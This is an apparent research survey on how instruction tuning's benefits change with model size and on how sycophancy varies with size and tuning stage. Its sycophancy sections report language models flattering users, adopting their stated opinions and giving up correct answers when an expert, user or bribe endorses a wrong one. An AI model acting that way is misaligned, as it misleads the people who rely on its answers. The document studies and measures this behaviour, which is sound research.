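The effect of instruction tuning grows with model size if tuned models improve more than base models, and shrinks if they improve less. T5's base models barely improve with size. In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested the versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters on MMLU. Their table implies base scores of about 23% and 25%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The tuned versions scored 49.2% and 54.5%, so the gain from tuning was about 3 points larger for the 11-billion-parameter model.

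These base scores probably understate how much T5 learned in pre-training, because its original task was to fill in missing stretches of text, which is poor preparation for answering exam questions. Part of T5's large gain may come from learning how to respond to a question at all. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM had a similar problem, and tuning raised its MMLU score from about 24% to 49%. The larger PaLM models could already do the test before tuning, so their scores rose less.

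### Tülu and the shrinking gain

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned four sizes of Meta's LLaMA family on the same mixture of seven datasets, some written by people and some generated by OpenAI's models. They called the tuned models Tülu. They used only supervised tuning and updated all of each model's parameters. The table shows the tuning effect in points.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
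|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +13.3 | +7.0 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K (school math) | +15.0 | +26.0 | +17.0 | +9.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | +5.5 | +4.0 | +2.4 | −3.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | +5.1 | +2.4 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +8.6 | +7.3 | +5.2 | +2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from instruction tuning. This is true on four of the five tests, but on GSM8K the 13-billion-parameter model gained most. The average gain across the tests falls from +9.5 at 7 billion parameters to +1.6 at 65 billion. The average at 65 billion is still positive despite losses on BIG-Bench Hard and TyDiQA.

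The evidence for a sign reversal on BIG-Bench Hard is suggestive but not strong. Assuming each effect has a standard error of 2 points, Q⁻ is (3.7/2)² = 3.4, which is below the critical value of 5.43 for four sizes. It would exceed the critical value of 2.71 for two sizes, but choosing the smallest and largest models after seeing the results would make the test too lenient. Wang and colleagues also tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on two other mixtures, and its BIG-Bench Hard score fell by 2.3 and 3.3 points. These results support the reversal less than they seem to, because all three losses are relative to the same base score. If the base model scored high by chance, all three losses would look larger than they are.

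Their explanation is that tuning does little for abilities a strong base model already has, and may make it forget some of them. A comparison with LLaMA-2, which Meta trained on more text, supports the first claim. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored almost the same as the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on four of the tests, and the same tuning data improved the two models by similar amounts.

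| Test | LLaMA-2 7B, base | Gain | LLaMA 13B, base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.8 | +7.4 | 42.3 | +7.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 | +25.0 | 14.5 | +26.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | +4.9 | 39.3 | +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | +7.1 | 28.6 | +7.3 |

Size may therefore matter mainly because larger models usually start out better at the test. If so, a trend measured on one generation of models won't hold at the same sizes in the next, because newer models reach the same ability with fewer parameters. But the starting score doesn't fully predict the gain. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gained only 0.3 points on MMLU, while the original 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, with a slightly higher base score, gained 3.1.

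The tests in the table also omit much of what instruction tuning is meant to improve. Wang and colleagues gave the tuned models open-ended requests and had GPT-4 compare their answers with an older OpenAI model's. The tuned models' win rate rose from 48.6% at 7 billion parameters to about 62% at 30 and 65 billion. The base models were not tested this way because they had little ability to follow instructions without further prompting. Tuning presumably helped a lot at every size, but without base scores nobody can calculate D or tell how it changed with size.

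### The tuning data can matter more than size

Wang and colleagues also tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 datasets separately. The model scored 14.5% on GSM8K before tuning. Tuning on a dataset of step-by-step reasoning raised this to 40.0%, while tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of over a thousand language tasks, lowered it to 4.0%. Super-NaturalInstructions also lowered the model's BIG-Bench Hard score from 39.3% to 4.5%, but raised its MMLU score by 7.4 points. These differences at a single size are larger than most of the differences between sizes in the Tülu table.

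Chia and colleagues found the same kind of variation when they tested whether models prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. Of two tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, Vicuna scored 4.1 points higher than the base model and Alpaca scored 12.3 points lower.

They also tested versions of LLaMA with 7 and 30 billion parameters whose developers had tuned them on the Alpaca data with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Tuning raised the average score on their problem-solving tests by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. So the benefit of tuning shrank with size for Tülu but not for Alpaca, although both started from LLaMA. The data, the tuning method and some of the tests differed, and any of these could explain the different results.

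### Whether the results conflict

The main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Tuned models | Architecture | Tuning data | Tests | Effect from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 0.4B to 137B | Decoder-only | About 40 tasks | Types of task absent from tuning | Harm, then gain |
| Flan-T5, 0.08B to 11B | Encoder-decoder | 1,836 tasks | Exams and reasoning tests | Gain grows |
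| Flan-PaLM, 8B to 540B | Decoder-only | 1,836 tasks | Exams and reasoning tests | Gain shrinks |
| Tülu, 7B to 65B | Decoder-only | Seven datasets | Exams, math, code and others | Gain shrinks, some losses |

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right and predict each next token. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 reads the whole input with one network and then writes the output with another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* presents the 68-billion-parameter threshold as an early finding about decoder-only models and notes that new architectures, better data or better training may lower such thresholds. Architecture alone can't explain why FLAN's smaller models did worse after instruction tuning, because the 8-billion-parameter PaLM is also decoder-only and gained about 16 points.

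The choice of tuning data can't easily explain it alone either. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN data and on the larger collection behind Flan-T5. Without examples in the prompt, the two versions scored 41.4% and 50.3% on MMLU. The newer data was better, but even with the older data the model scored well above the 23% that Chia and colleagues' results imply for its base version. (They put five examples in the prompt, so the comparison is rough.)

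A third difference is how closely the test tasks resembled the tuning tasks. The tuning data for Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM excluded MMLU but included other question-answering tasks, which could have helped with MMLU. Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of the type they were testing from the tuning data. Both results could be correct if tuning improves a small model on tasks similar to those in its tuning data but harms it on unfamiliar ones. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on the newer collection with whole types of task removed would test this. A loss on the removed tasks would suggest that the stricter test explains the disagreement, while a gain would point to the data or the base model.

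The results are therefore consistent with one another if each is applied only to the models, tuning data and tests it came from. The Flan-PaLM results refute the broader claim that instruction tuning always harms decoder-only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the FLAN results refute the claim that it always helps them.

### How surveys summarised the evidence

Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters "can all benefit" from instruction tuning. These endpoints match the smallest T5 and the largest PaLM, but nobody measured the whole range in a single family. T5 covers the lower part and PaLM the upper part. They overlap only around 8 to 11 billion parameters, where they differ in architecture and pre-training.

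The word "can" may also mean either that, for each tested size, some tuning data helps, or that instruction tuning in general helps at every size. Chung and colleagues' results support the first reading, and FLAN's losses count against only the second. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) is closer to the second reading. It describes instruction tuning as "proving effective across models of various scales" over the same range, and says it is evidently effective across architectures too. The survey reports elsewhere that LaMDA-PT benefited only from 68 billion parameters upward, but its general statement omits this exception.

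The 2025 survey also states that instruction tuning boosts performance as the number of parameters increases, which is easy to misread as saying that larger models gain more from tuning. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), another survey, states more clearly that tuned models' scores rise with size. Larger Flan-PaLM models scored higher but gained less from tuning.

Whether size or tuning matters more depends on the model family. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* notes that the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat the tuned 8-billion-parameter version, and suggests that size may matter more than extra tuning data. Chia and colleagues found that the smallest Flan-T5 beat the largest untuned T5, and they advise researchers with few resources to concentrate on better tuning data and methods. Both observations can be true, because PaLM improved greatly with size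 before tuning and T5 hardly did.

### The alignment tax

In Anthropic's early papers, the effect of a different tuning stage changed sign as models grew. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues gave models with up to 52 billion parameters a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant at work. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were present. Small models lost some ability on other tasks, such as programming, while large ones lost little or nothing. A loss of ability that results from training a model to behave well is called an "alignment tax".

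Yuntao Bai and colleagues used RLHF the following year, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After RLHF, their smaller models did worse on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about as well as before when it contained some.

The reversal is in the same direction as FLAN's, but it doesn't confirm the capacity explanation, because the training was different. The large models' gain may also have another explanation. Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. If tuning helps only when they are missing, it may be teaching the model to recognise what kind of answer a question needs, without making it better at finding that answer.

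Later summaries sometimes leave out the role of size here too. Longpre and colleagues cite Bai's paper, among others, for the claim that tuning on human feedback improves open-ended answers but worsens performance on more traditional language tasks. They don't mention that Bai's larger models mostly avoided this loss. However, size alone doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, since OpenAI saw losses on some public tests when it trained InstructGPT, even at 175 billion parameters.

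### Very small models

In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) extend the evidence to smaller models. They trained models with 100 and 140 million parameters for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that limits training text to roughly what a child encounters. They pre-trained each model on about 91 million words, then tuned it on telephone conversations, on questions and answers based on Simple Wikipedia, or on both.

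The base and tuned models were first trained further on each of a set of standard language tasks. At least one tuned version then beat the base model on every task, though the differences were small and no version won consistently. This is weak evidence of a benefit because there were five tuned versions. If only chance separated the six models, at least one tuned version would still beat the base model on five out of six tasks, on average. The tuned models had also processed an extra 180 million words of training text, which might have helped them whatever its format.

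When Capone and colleagues tested the models without further training, they found no clear trend for or against instruction tuning. They suggest that at this scale tuning may bias a model towards conversation and factual questions and weaken its general command of language. That resembles the capacity explanation, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. The results also don't give a trend with size, because one model has only 1.4 times as many parameters as the other, and the two differ in vocabulary and number of layers.

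### Learned quirks in Tülu 3

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models, looking for habits that a model picks up from accidental patterns in its tuning data. In the data for Tülu 3, for example, formal words such as "elucidate" appear mostly in programming questions, and the tuned model sometimes writes code when a user phrases an ordinary request formally.

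Such habits can affect test scores. Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to resemble a part of the tuning data where the expected answers are very short. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, was barely affected. The measured effect of tuning can therefore depend on how closely a test's format matches some part of the tuning data.

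Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to see whether larger models avoid these habits. All three sizes had the same supervised tuning data and similar training afterwards. They tested three habits: giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, leaving out any introduction when the prompt contains "Write a Python function", and using a particular solution format when a math problem includes a character's backstory. The smallest model showed the habits most consistently, but all three sizes had clearly learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size.

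With only three habits at three sizes, a modest trend could easily have gone unnoticed. The results also don't measure the tuning effect D(s). Murray and colleagues compared each tuned model's behaviour with and without the triggering feature:

E_tuned(s) = Y_tuned(s, with trigger) − Y_tuned(s, without trigger).

A base model might already answer more briefly in Malay, and the size of that difference might vary between the three base models. To isolate what tuning added, one would run the same comparison on each base model and subtract E_base(s) from E_tuned(s). Murray and colleagues showed that tuning was the source of another habit, ending certain math solutions with "I hope it is correct". When they removed the phrase from the tuning data, the trained models never used it.

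## How sycophancy varies with size and tuning stage

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In opinion sycophancy, the model adopts a user's stated view on a question with no agreed answer, such as a political one. In factual sycophancy, the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when someone in the prompt endorses the wrong one. In several studies, larger models showed more opinion sycophancy, but in the broadest study of factual sycophancy, larger tuned models showed less.

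### Opinion sycophancy before any tuning

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported an influential early result in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Their prompts begin with a short biography of the user. In one, Alice says she researches language processing and disagrees that most work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the model agrees with nearly the same claim and gives it two answers to choose from. Other prompts cover philosophy and politics. A model that ignored the biographies would side with the user about half the time.

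Perez and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, after various amounts of RLHF. The larger models sided with the user far more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the pattern was already present before any RLHF. Perez and colleagues thought base models might learn it from discussion sites where people with similar views talk to each other.

Later papers disagree about what this showed for RLHF. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that RLHF neither increased nor removed sycophancy. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, write in one place that RLHF increased it and in another that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

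### The test on OpenAI's base models

A writer known as nostalgebraist found the result startling because nothing in Alice's prompt indicates that the assistant shares her views, so a base model's strong preference for her answer looks like a badly calibrated guess. After a quick test in 2022, nostalgebraist ran the language-processing questions on OpenAI's models more carefully in 2023 and found that agreement did not rise with size. The base model davinci, the largest GPT-3, sided with the user 53.7% of the time (confidence interval 51.2% to 56.4%), and a newer base model, davinci-002, did so 53.5% of the time.

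In the 2022 test, two of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, sided with the user 95% and 93% of the time. An earlier tuned model, text-davinci-001, did so only 60% of the time, although OpenAI had given it the same general type of tuning as text-davinci-002. nostalgebraist suggested that the human feedback data might have differed.

The 2022 scores are also weak evidence that the effect of tuning depends on model size. If davinci was the parent of text-davinci-001, tuning raised its agreement from 49% to 60%. The same type of tuning left the smaller curie model at about chance, with 48% before and 46% after.

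In the discussion that followed, people proposed three explanations for the conflict with Anthropic's result. One was that the two results used different statistics. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability a model gave the user's answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more probable one. A model that always gives the user's answer a probability of 0.55 would score 55% by the average and 100% by the count. When nostalgebraist recalculated the results as a count, they barely changed.

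The prompt was another possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's prompts ended with the start of the assistant's answer, "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist's had left out. Adding it raised davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, so the wording did not explain the gap either.

The third was that Anthropic's "zero steps" model might not have been a true base model. It might already have been trained to imitate the effect of Anthropic's helpful-assistant prompt, which could have made it agreeable. But Perez said the paper used no such training, before RLHF or otherwise.

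The trend in Anthropic's base models did not appear in OpenAI's. Size can't explain the difference, because davinci has 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model. A researcher at OpenAI later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Pre-training data is an obvious remaining possible explanation. People agree with each other on some websites and argue on others, and a base model's answer may depend on which kind of website the prompt resembles.

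### PaLM and the professor of mathematics

Wei and colleagues ran the same three sets of opinion questions on Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Each step made the model roughly eight to nine times larger, so the increase was slowing. Instruction tuning, here meaning only supervised tuning, raised agreement at every size, by 26.0% for the smallest model.

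Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, but they suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches a user's biography, which a model must do to side with that user. If so, low agreement in a small model could reflect poor comprehension more than independence. When they removed the biographies, no model strongly preferred the options the users would have chosen.

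Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked the tuned models whether they agreed. All but the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who believed the sum, models of every size tended to agree. They report this test only for tuned models, so it can't show what tuning contributed.

The effect of their proposed remedy depended on model size. They tuned the models further on examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion of it. The larger models then almost always rejected the false sums, whatever the professor said, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every one. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to judge the claims in the training examples. They had removed the claims each model got wrong, but a model that guesses will get some right by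 luck, and those claims stay in. Without this filtering, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically.

### Truth margin, push and flip

Factual sycophancy needs a different measure, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it already preferred that answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They call a model "instruction-tuned" if it has been through the developer's whole pipeline. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. They kept a question for a given model only if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one and also produced the correct answer in its own words at least once in 20 attempts.

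The truth margin is the model's preference for the correct answer before anyone applies pressure:

S₀ = log P(a) − log P(b).

De Marez and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt and measured the margin again, as S₁. The push is the margin lost, S₀ − S₁. The model flips, meaning it comes to prefer the wrong answer, when the push is larger than the truth margin.

In an invented example, tuning a small model and a large one increases both the truth margin and the push in each, but makes the small model worse and the large one better.

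| Model | Truth margin | Push | Margin under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | Holds |
| Small, tuned | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | Flips |
| Large, base | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | Flips |
| Large, tuned | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | Holds |

In the small model, tuning adds 0.5 to the margin and 1.2 to the push, so the push exceeds the margin. In the large model, tuning adds 4.0 to the margin and only 1.8 to the push. Pressure lowers the margin most in the large tuned model, but that model still gives the correct answer a probability of 88%.

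De Marez and colleagues tested 13 added sentences, eight of which endorsed the wrong answer. An expert's endorsement flipped the models in 55% of cases, a random person's in 46% and a majority's in 21%. When the user endorsed the answer, the rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. Offering a bribe for the wrong answer flipped the models in 33% of cases. The other five sentences were controls that endorsed nothing, such as a user saying that they were a professor. These flipped the models in fewer than 1% of cases, so the models were responding to the endorsement and not merely to the user's status.

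### Where the tuning effect reversed

De Marez and colleagues summarised each model by its worst-case flip rate, the highest rate that any one sentence produced. In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the tuned model had the lower rate. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

Among pairs above the median size of 7 billion parameters, the advantage of the tuned models was statistically significant (p = 0.006 in the simplest test). Among pairs below the median, there was no reliable difference in either direction (p = 0.77). However, when tuning made one of these smaller pairs worse, the worst-case flip rate typically rose by 42 percentage points, compared with a typical fall of 9 points when tuning improved it.

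The effect reverses sign in the pooled data, but 7 billion parameters is only the median size tested, not a measured threshold. As size increased, the effect changed once from harmful to beneficial and stayed beneficial only in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In the other four families it went back and forth, so a developer choosing between two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model would have to test both.

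Qwen3-14B is hard to reconcile with a simple size threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether it is an isolated case, because the base version of Qwen3-32B hasn't been released.

De Marez and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion parameters, one-fiftieth the size of the largest open models. The benefit may not continue above that size, since in Wei and colleagues' test a tuned PaLM with 540 billion parameters still agreed with false sums when the user was a professor who endorsed them. However, that model's tuning was older and simpler, and the effect of the tuning is unknown because there is no score for the base model.

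### What tuning changed

To separate the two parts of the effect, De Marez and colleagues compared base and tuned models on questions that both preferred to answer correctly. Tuning increased the truth margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 47,000. It increased the push by only 2.67. The overall flip rate on these questions fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

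The push is larger in tuned models partly because they give more extreme probabilities in general. Their truth margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as the base models'. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the spread of that model's own margins, the difference between base and tuned models almost vanished. The gain in truth margin also shrank but remained large. In models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, though, the tuned versions were easier to push even after this adjustment, which helps explain why tuning often failed to protect them.

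*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, in a base model and its tuned version. Among the early heads that carry a user's stated opinion, the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model as in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer had hardly changed. This fits with a larger push from the user's opinion after tuning, but less well with De Marez and colleagues' finding that most of the change is in the truth margin. The two studies measure different things, so they may not conflict.

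The benefit of tuning also varied with the kind of pressure. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 when the sentence cited someone else, but by only 0.7 for bribes, so a researcher who tested only bribes could have concluded that tuning does nothing. Yet the truth margin had grown by the same amount in every case. A typical question moved far from the threshold, but questions near it moved in both directions. Under bribery, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, and gave up 301 that the base models had kept.

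### Why flat flip rates hid growing margins

Flip rates fell steadily with size in the tuned models but showed no clear trend in the base models. Size still seemed to help base models resist. When De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest base models in each family, the larger one had the higher margin under pressure on 81% of the items.

A flip rate can miss a change in margin because it depends only on whether the margin is positive or negative. Suppose that under pressure a small base model has margins of −5 on one question and +3 on another, and a larger one has −2 and +6. The larger model's margins are both 3 higher, but each model flips on one of the two questions.

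Opposing changes also hid some of the improvement. As the base models grew, their truth margins increased by a median of 2.88, but they also became slightly easier to push. The larger models kept 716 answers that the smaller ones had given up, but gave up 129 that the smaller ones had kept. In the tuned models, the truth margin grew by 7.68 and the push shrank, so both changes reduced flipping. When De Marez and colleagues simulated flip rates with the average margins and pushes set equal across base and tuned models, about 80% of the interaction between tuning and size disappeared.

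### Opinions and facts in the same models

If a model has no prior preference between two opinions, its margin is close to zero and almost any push will flip its answer. Tuning that increases both margin and push could therefore make a model more sycophantic about opinions and less sycophantic about facts.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found this combination in three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage. They tested sycophancy about opinions with questions from Perez and colleagues. To test it about facts, they asked a model math or medical questions, objected to its correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and recorded how often it changed to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

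| Model | Test | Base | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Opinions | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Facts | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Facts | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Facts | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

From the base model to the final one, sycophancy about opinions rose by 20 to 22 points in all three families, while sycophancy about facts fell by 11 to 23 points. Whether tuning appears to make models more sycophantic therefore depends on which kind of sycophancy is tested. The truth margin could plausibly explain the difference, but Yang and colleagues did not measure it.

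Much of the rise in sycophancy about opinions came with supervised tuning. Across all three tests, the third of which measured flattery in personal advice, the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, sycophancy about opinions rose most during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which came after preference tuning. Each family was tested at only one size, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

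Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Base models already gave weight to a wrong claim placed in the prompt before the question, and more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every tuned checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base version.

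Yao and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Yang and colleagues, whose base models changed their correct answers more often than the tuned ones. But the two studies used different methods. Yang and colleagues challenged the models with arguments and citations, and had another model judge their free-form replies. Yao and colleagues objected without giving reasons, and measured the probabilities the models gave each answer letter. A base model may resist an objection without reasons but still follow a detailed argument for a wrong answer.

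Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. De Marez and colleagues found that larger truth margins protect tuned models, but they applied pressure within a single prompt, so this protection may not carry over to conversations.

### A study with the opposite size trend

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy tends to rise with model scale. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) report the reverse in *SycoPhantasy* for six tuned models that process both images and text. The models scored how well portraits of fantasy characters matched written descriptions, and gave reasons. The paper counts a response as sycophantic if the score was at least 70 out of 100 but the reasons mentioned less than 30% of the described features,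 weighted by how distinctive they were. The sycophancy rate was 22.3% for the smallest model, with 450 million parameters, and 6.0% for one with 7 billion. The correlation between this rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

That correlation depends heavily on the smallest model. Among the other five, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, it is about −0.71, which could easily be chance with so few models. Two models with 7 billion parameters had rates of 10.5% and 6.0%. The models also come from six developers, and Shah and colleagues tested no base versions, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the models.

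More importantly, the test doesn't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. A small model that gives a high score and a vague explanation may just be bad at describing pictures. This result doesn't contradict the rise that Perez and colleagues found, because the two studies use "sycophancy" for different behaviours.

### How preference data can set the direction

Different definitions of sycophancy can't explain every difference in results. OpenAI's tuned models differed widely on a single set of questions, and so did the effect of the preference stage across Yang and colleagues' three model families. One possible reason, according to Shapira and colleagues' theory, is that preference tuning increases agreement if a model's agreeing responses tend to receive higher rewards than its corrections.

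Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before preference tuning. For each response, calculate e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the tuning. Let m₁ be the average of this quantity over agreeing responses and m₀ its average over correcting ones. Under ideal tuning, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀].

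The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. With weak tuning, that depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward, but with strong tuning, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the sign.

The size of the change also depends on p. If m₁ is e (about 2.7) times m₀, a model that agrees half the time would rise to 73%. One that knows the subject well and agrees only 2% of the time would rise to about 5%. If larger models are more confident of the facts, the same rewards should therefore do them less harm.

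Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about direction with public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. This increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others. A preference stage could therefore increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of questions.

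The rewards used in tuning come largely from human judgements. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and found that people tended to prefer both truthful responses and responses that matched the user's beliefs. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback on users' work became more biased and it repeated their mistakes more often. Both kinds of sycophancy were already present when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

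Shapira and colleagues' theory has no term for model size, and it can't produce a sign reversal if m₁ and m₀ are fixed. But m₁ and m₀ are averages over responses the model itself writes, and larger models may write better corrections. This could matter because, in Sharma and colleagues' results, the reward model for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake. Training with the same reward model might therefore make a small model agree with the user if it can only write bare corrections, but make a larger model correct the user if it can explain the mistake. Sharma and colleagues didn't vary the size of the model writing the corrections, so this explanation of the reversal is still a conjecture.

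## What evidence would justify a universal statement about instruction tuning

In the study of factual sycophancy by De Marez and colleagues, instruction-tuned models gave up correct answers less often on average. Tuning improved 17 of the 23 matched pairs but made the other six worse. Whether it is true that instruction tuning helps language models resist false claims therefore depends on how many exceptions that statement allows.

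### Four readings of one sentence

"Instruction tuning increases X" could mean that tuning increases X in every model, in most models, or on average across models. It could also be a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't say how many members it covers. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example "Boys play with trucks". One boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks", but the generic can still be true.

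The table applies each reading to the claim that tuning helps models resist false claims.

| Reading | What would refute it | Result in the sycophancy study |
|---|---|---|
| Every model | One true exception | Six apparent exceptions in 23 pairs |
| Most models | Evidence that tuning helps half of them or fewer | 17 of 23 pairs improved |
| Average across models | An average effect of zero or less | Flip rate fell by 7.0 points |
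| Generic | No fixed number of exceptions | Compatible with all of the above |

The counts of pairs use each model's worst-case flip rate, and the 7.0 points is the fall in the overall rate.

A small drop could be due to chance, so an apparent exception refutes the universal statement only if it is real. The Gail and Simon test checks whether chance could explain the apparent exceptions in a whole set of effects. Chance is unlikely to explain all six exceptions here, because the drop in the smaller models was typically 42 points.

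An average can rise even if most models get worse. If tuning lowers nine models' scores by 1 point each and raises a tenth model's by 30, the average effect is +2.1. An average near zero can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of seven models in 54 languages, estimates the effect of "fertility", a measure of how many tokens a model's tokenizer splits words into. The effect had opposite signs in different models, so a single pooled estimate was close to zero. *DEPART* therefore estimates the effect separately for each model.

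A statement of the form "instruction tuning does X" generalizes across tuning recipes as well as models, and usually across tests and prompts too. A researcher might use it to describe evidence from most models under one recipe, or from many recipes applied to one model.

### How people read generics

Scientists often state their results as generics. "Tuning lowers the flip rate" is a generic and sounds like a law, whereas "tuning lowered the flip rate" describes what happened in an experiment. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, found at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of the psychology articles they sampled. Readers in their study judged results worded as generics to be more important and more generalizable than results in the past tense.

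People also accept generics on little evidence but interpret them strongly. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) cites experiments by Cimpian and colleagues in which people easily accepted statements about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", but when told one, took it to be true of almost all the animals. Similarly, if a researcher has seen tuning help in most of her models and writes "tuning helps", her readers may take her to mean nearly all models.

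Scientists may not notice this. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how scientists, laypeople and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpret generics about research findings. Laypeople judged the findings more generalizable and credible than most scientists did, and the chatbots rated them higher still. These studies were not about claims in AI research, and specialists who read such claims every day may be more cautious, but laypeople and chatbots also read AI papers.

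One defense of broad wording is that a bold claim invites others to look for exceptions. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, calls this approach "fast" generalization: researchers assume that a finding holds everywhere until someone shows otherwise. In the "slow" approach, they claim only what they tested and widen the claim as they vary more of the conditions. Fast generalization works if someone looks for the exceptions and readers treat the claim as a conjecture until then, but the research on generics suggests that readers don't treat such claims as conjectures.

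### Questions, models and the sampling unit

De Marez and colleagues made 28,704 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, but these involved only 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. The uncertainty around the 7.0-point benefit depends on the sampling unit, which is the kind of thing the result is supposed to generalise over.

With questions as the sampling unit, the 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 8.9 points, which describes how much the result might change if the same models answered different questions of the same kind. With model pairs as the sampling unit, the benefit is uncertain, because tuning helps at some model sizes and hurts at others. The data therefore support a claim about these 23 pairs, but they don't show that tuning would help a model outside this set.

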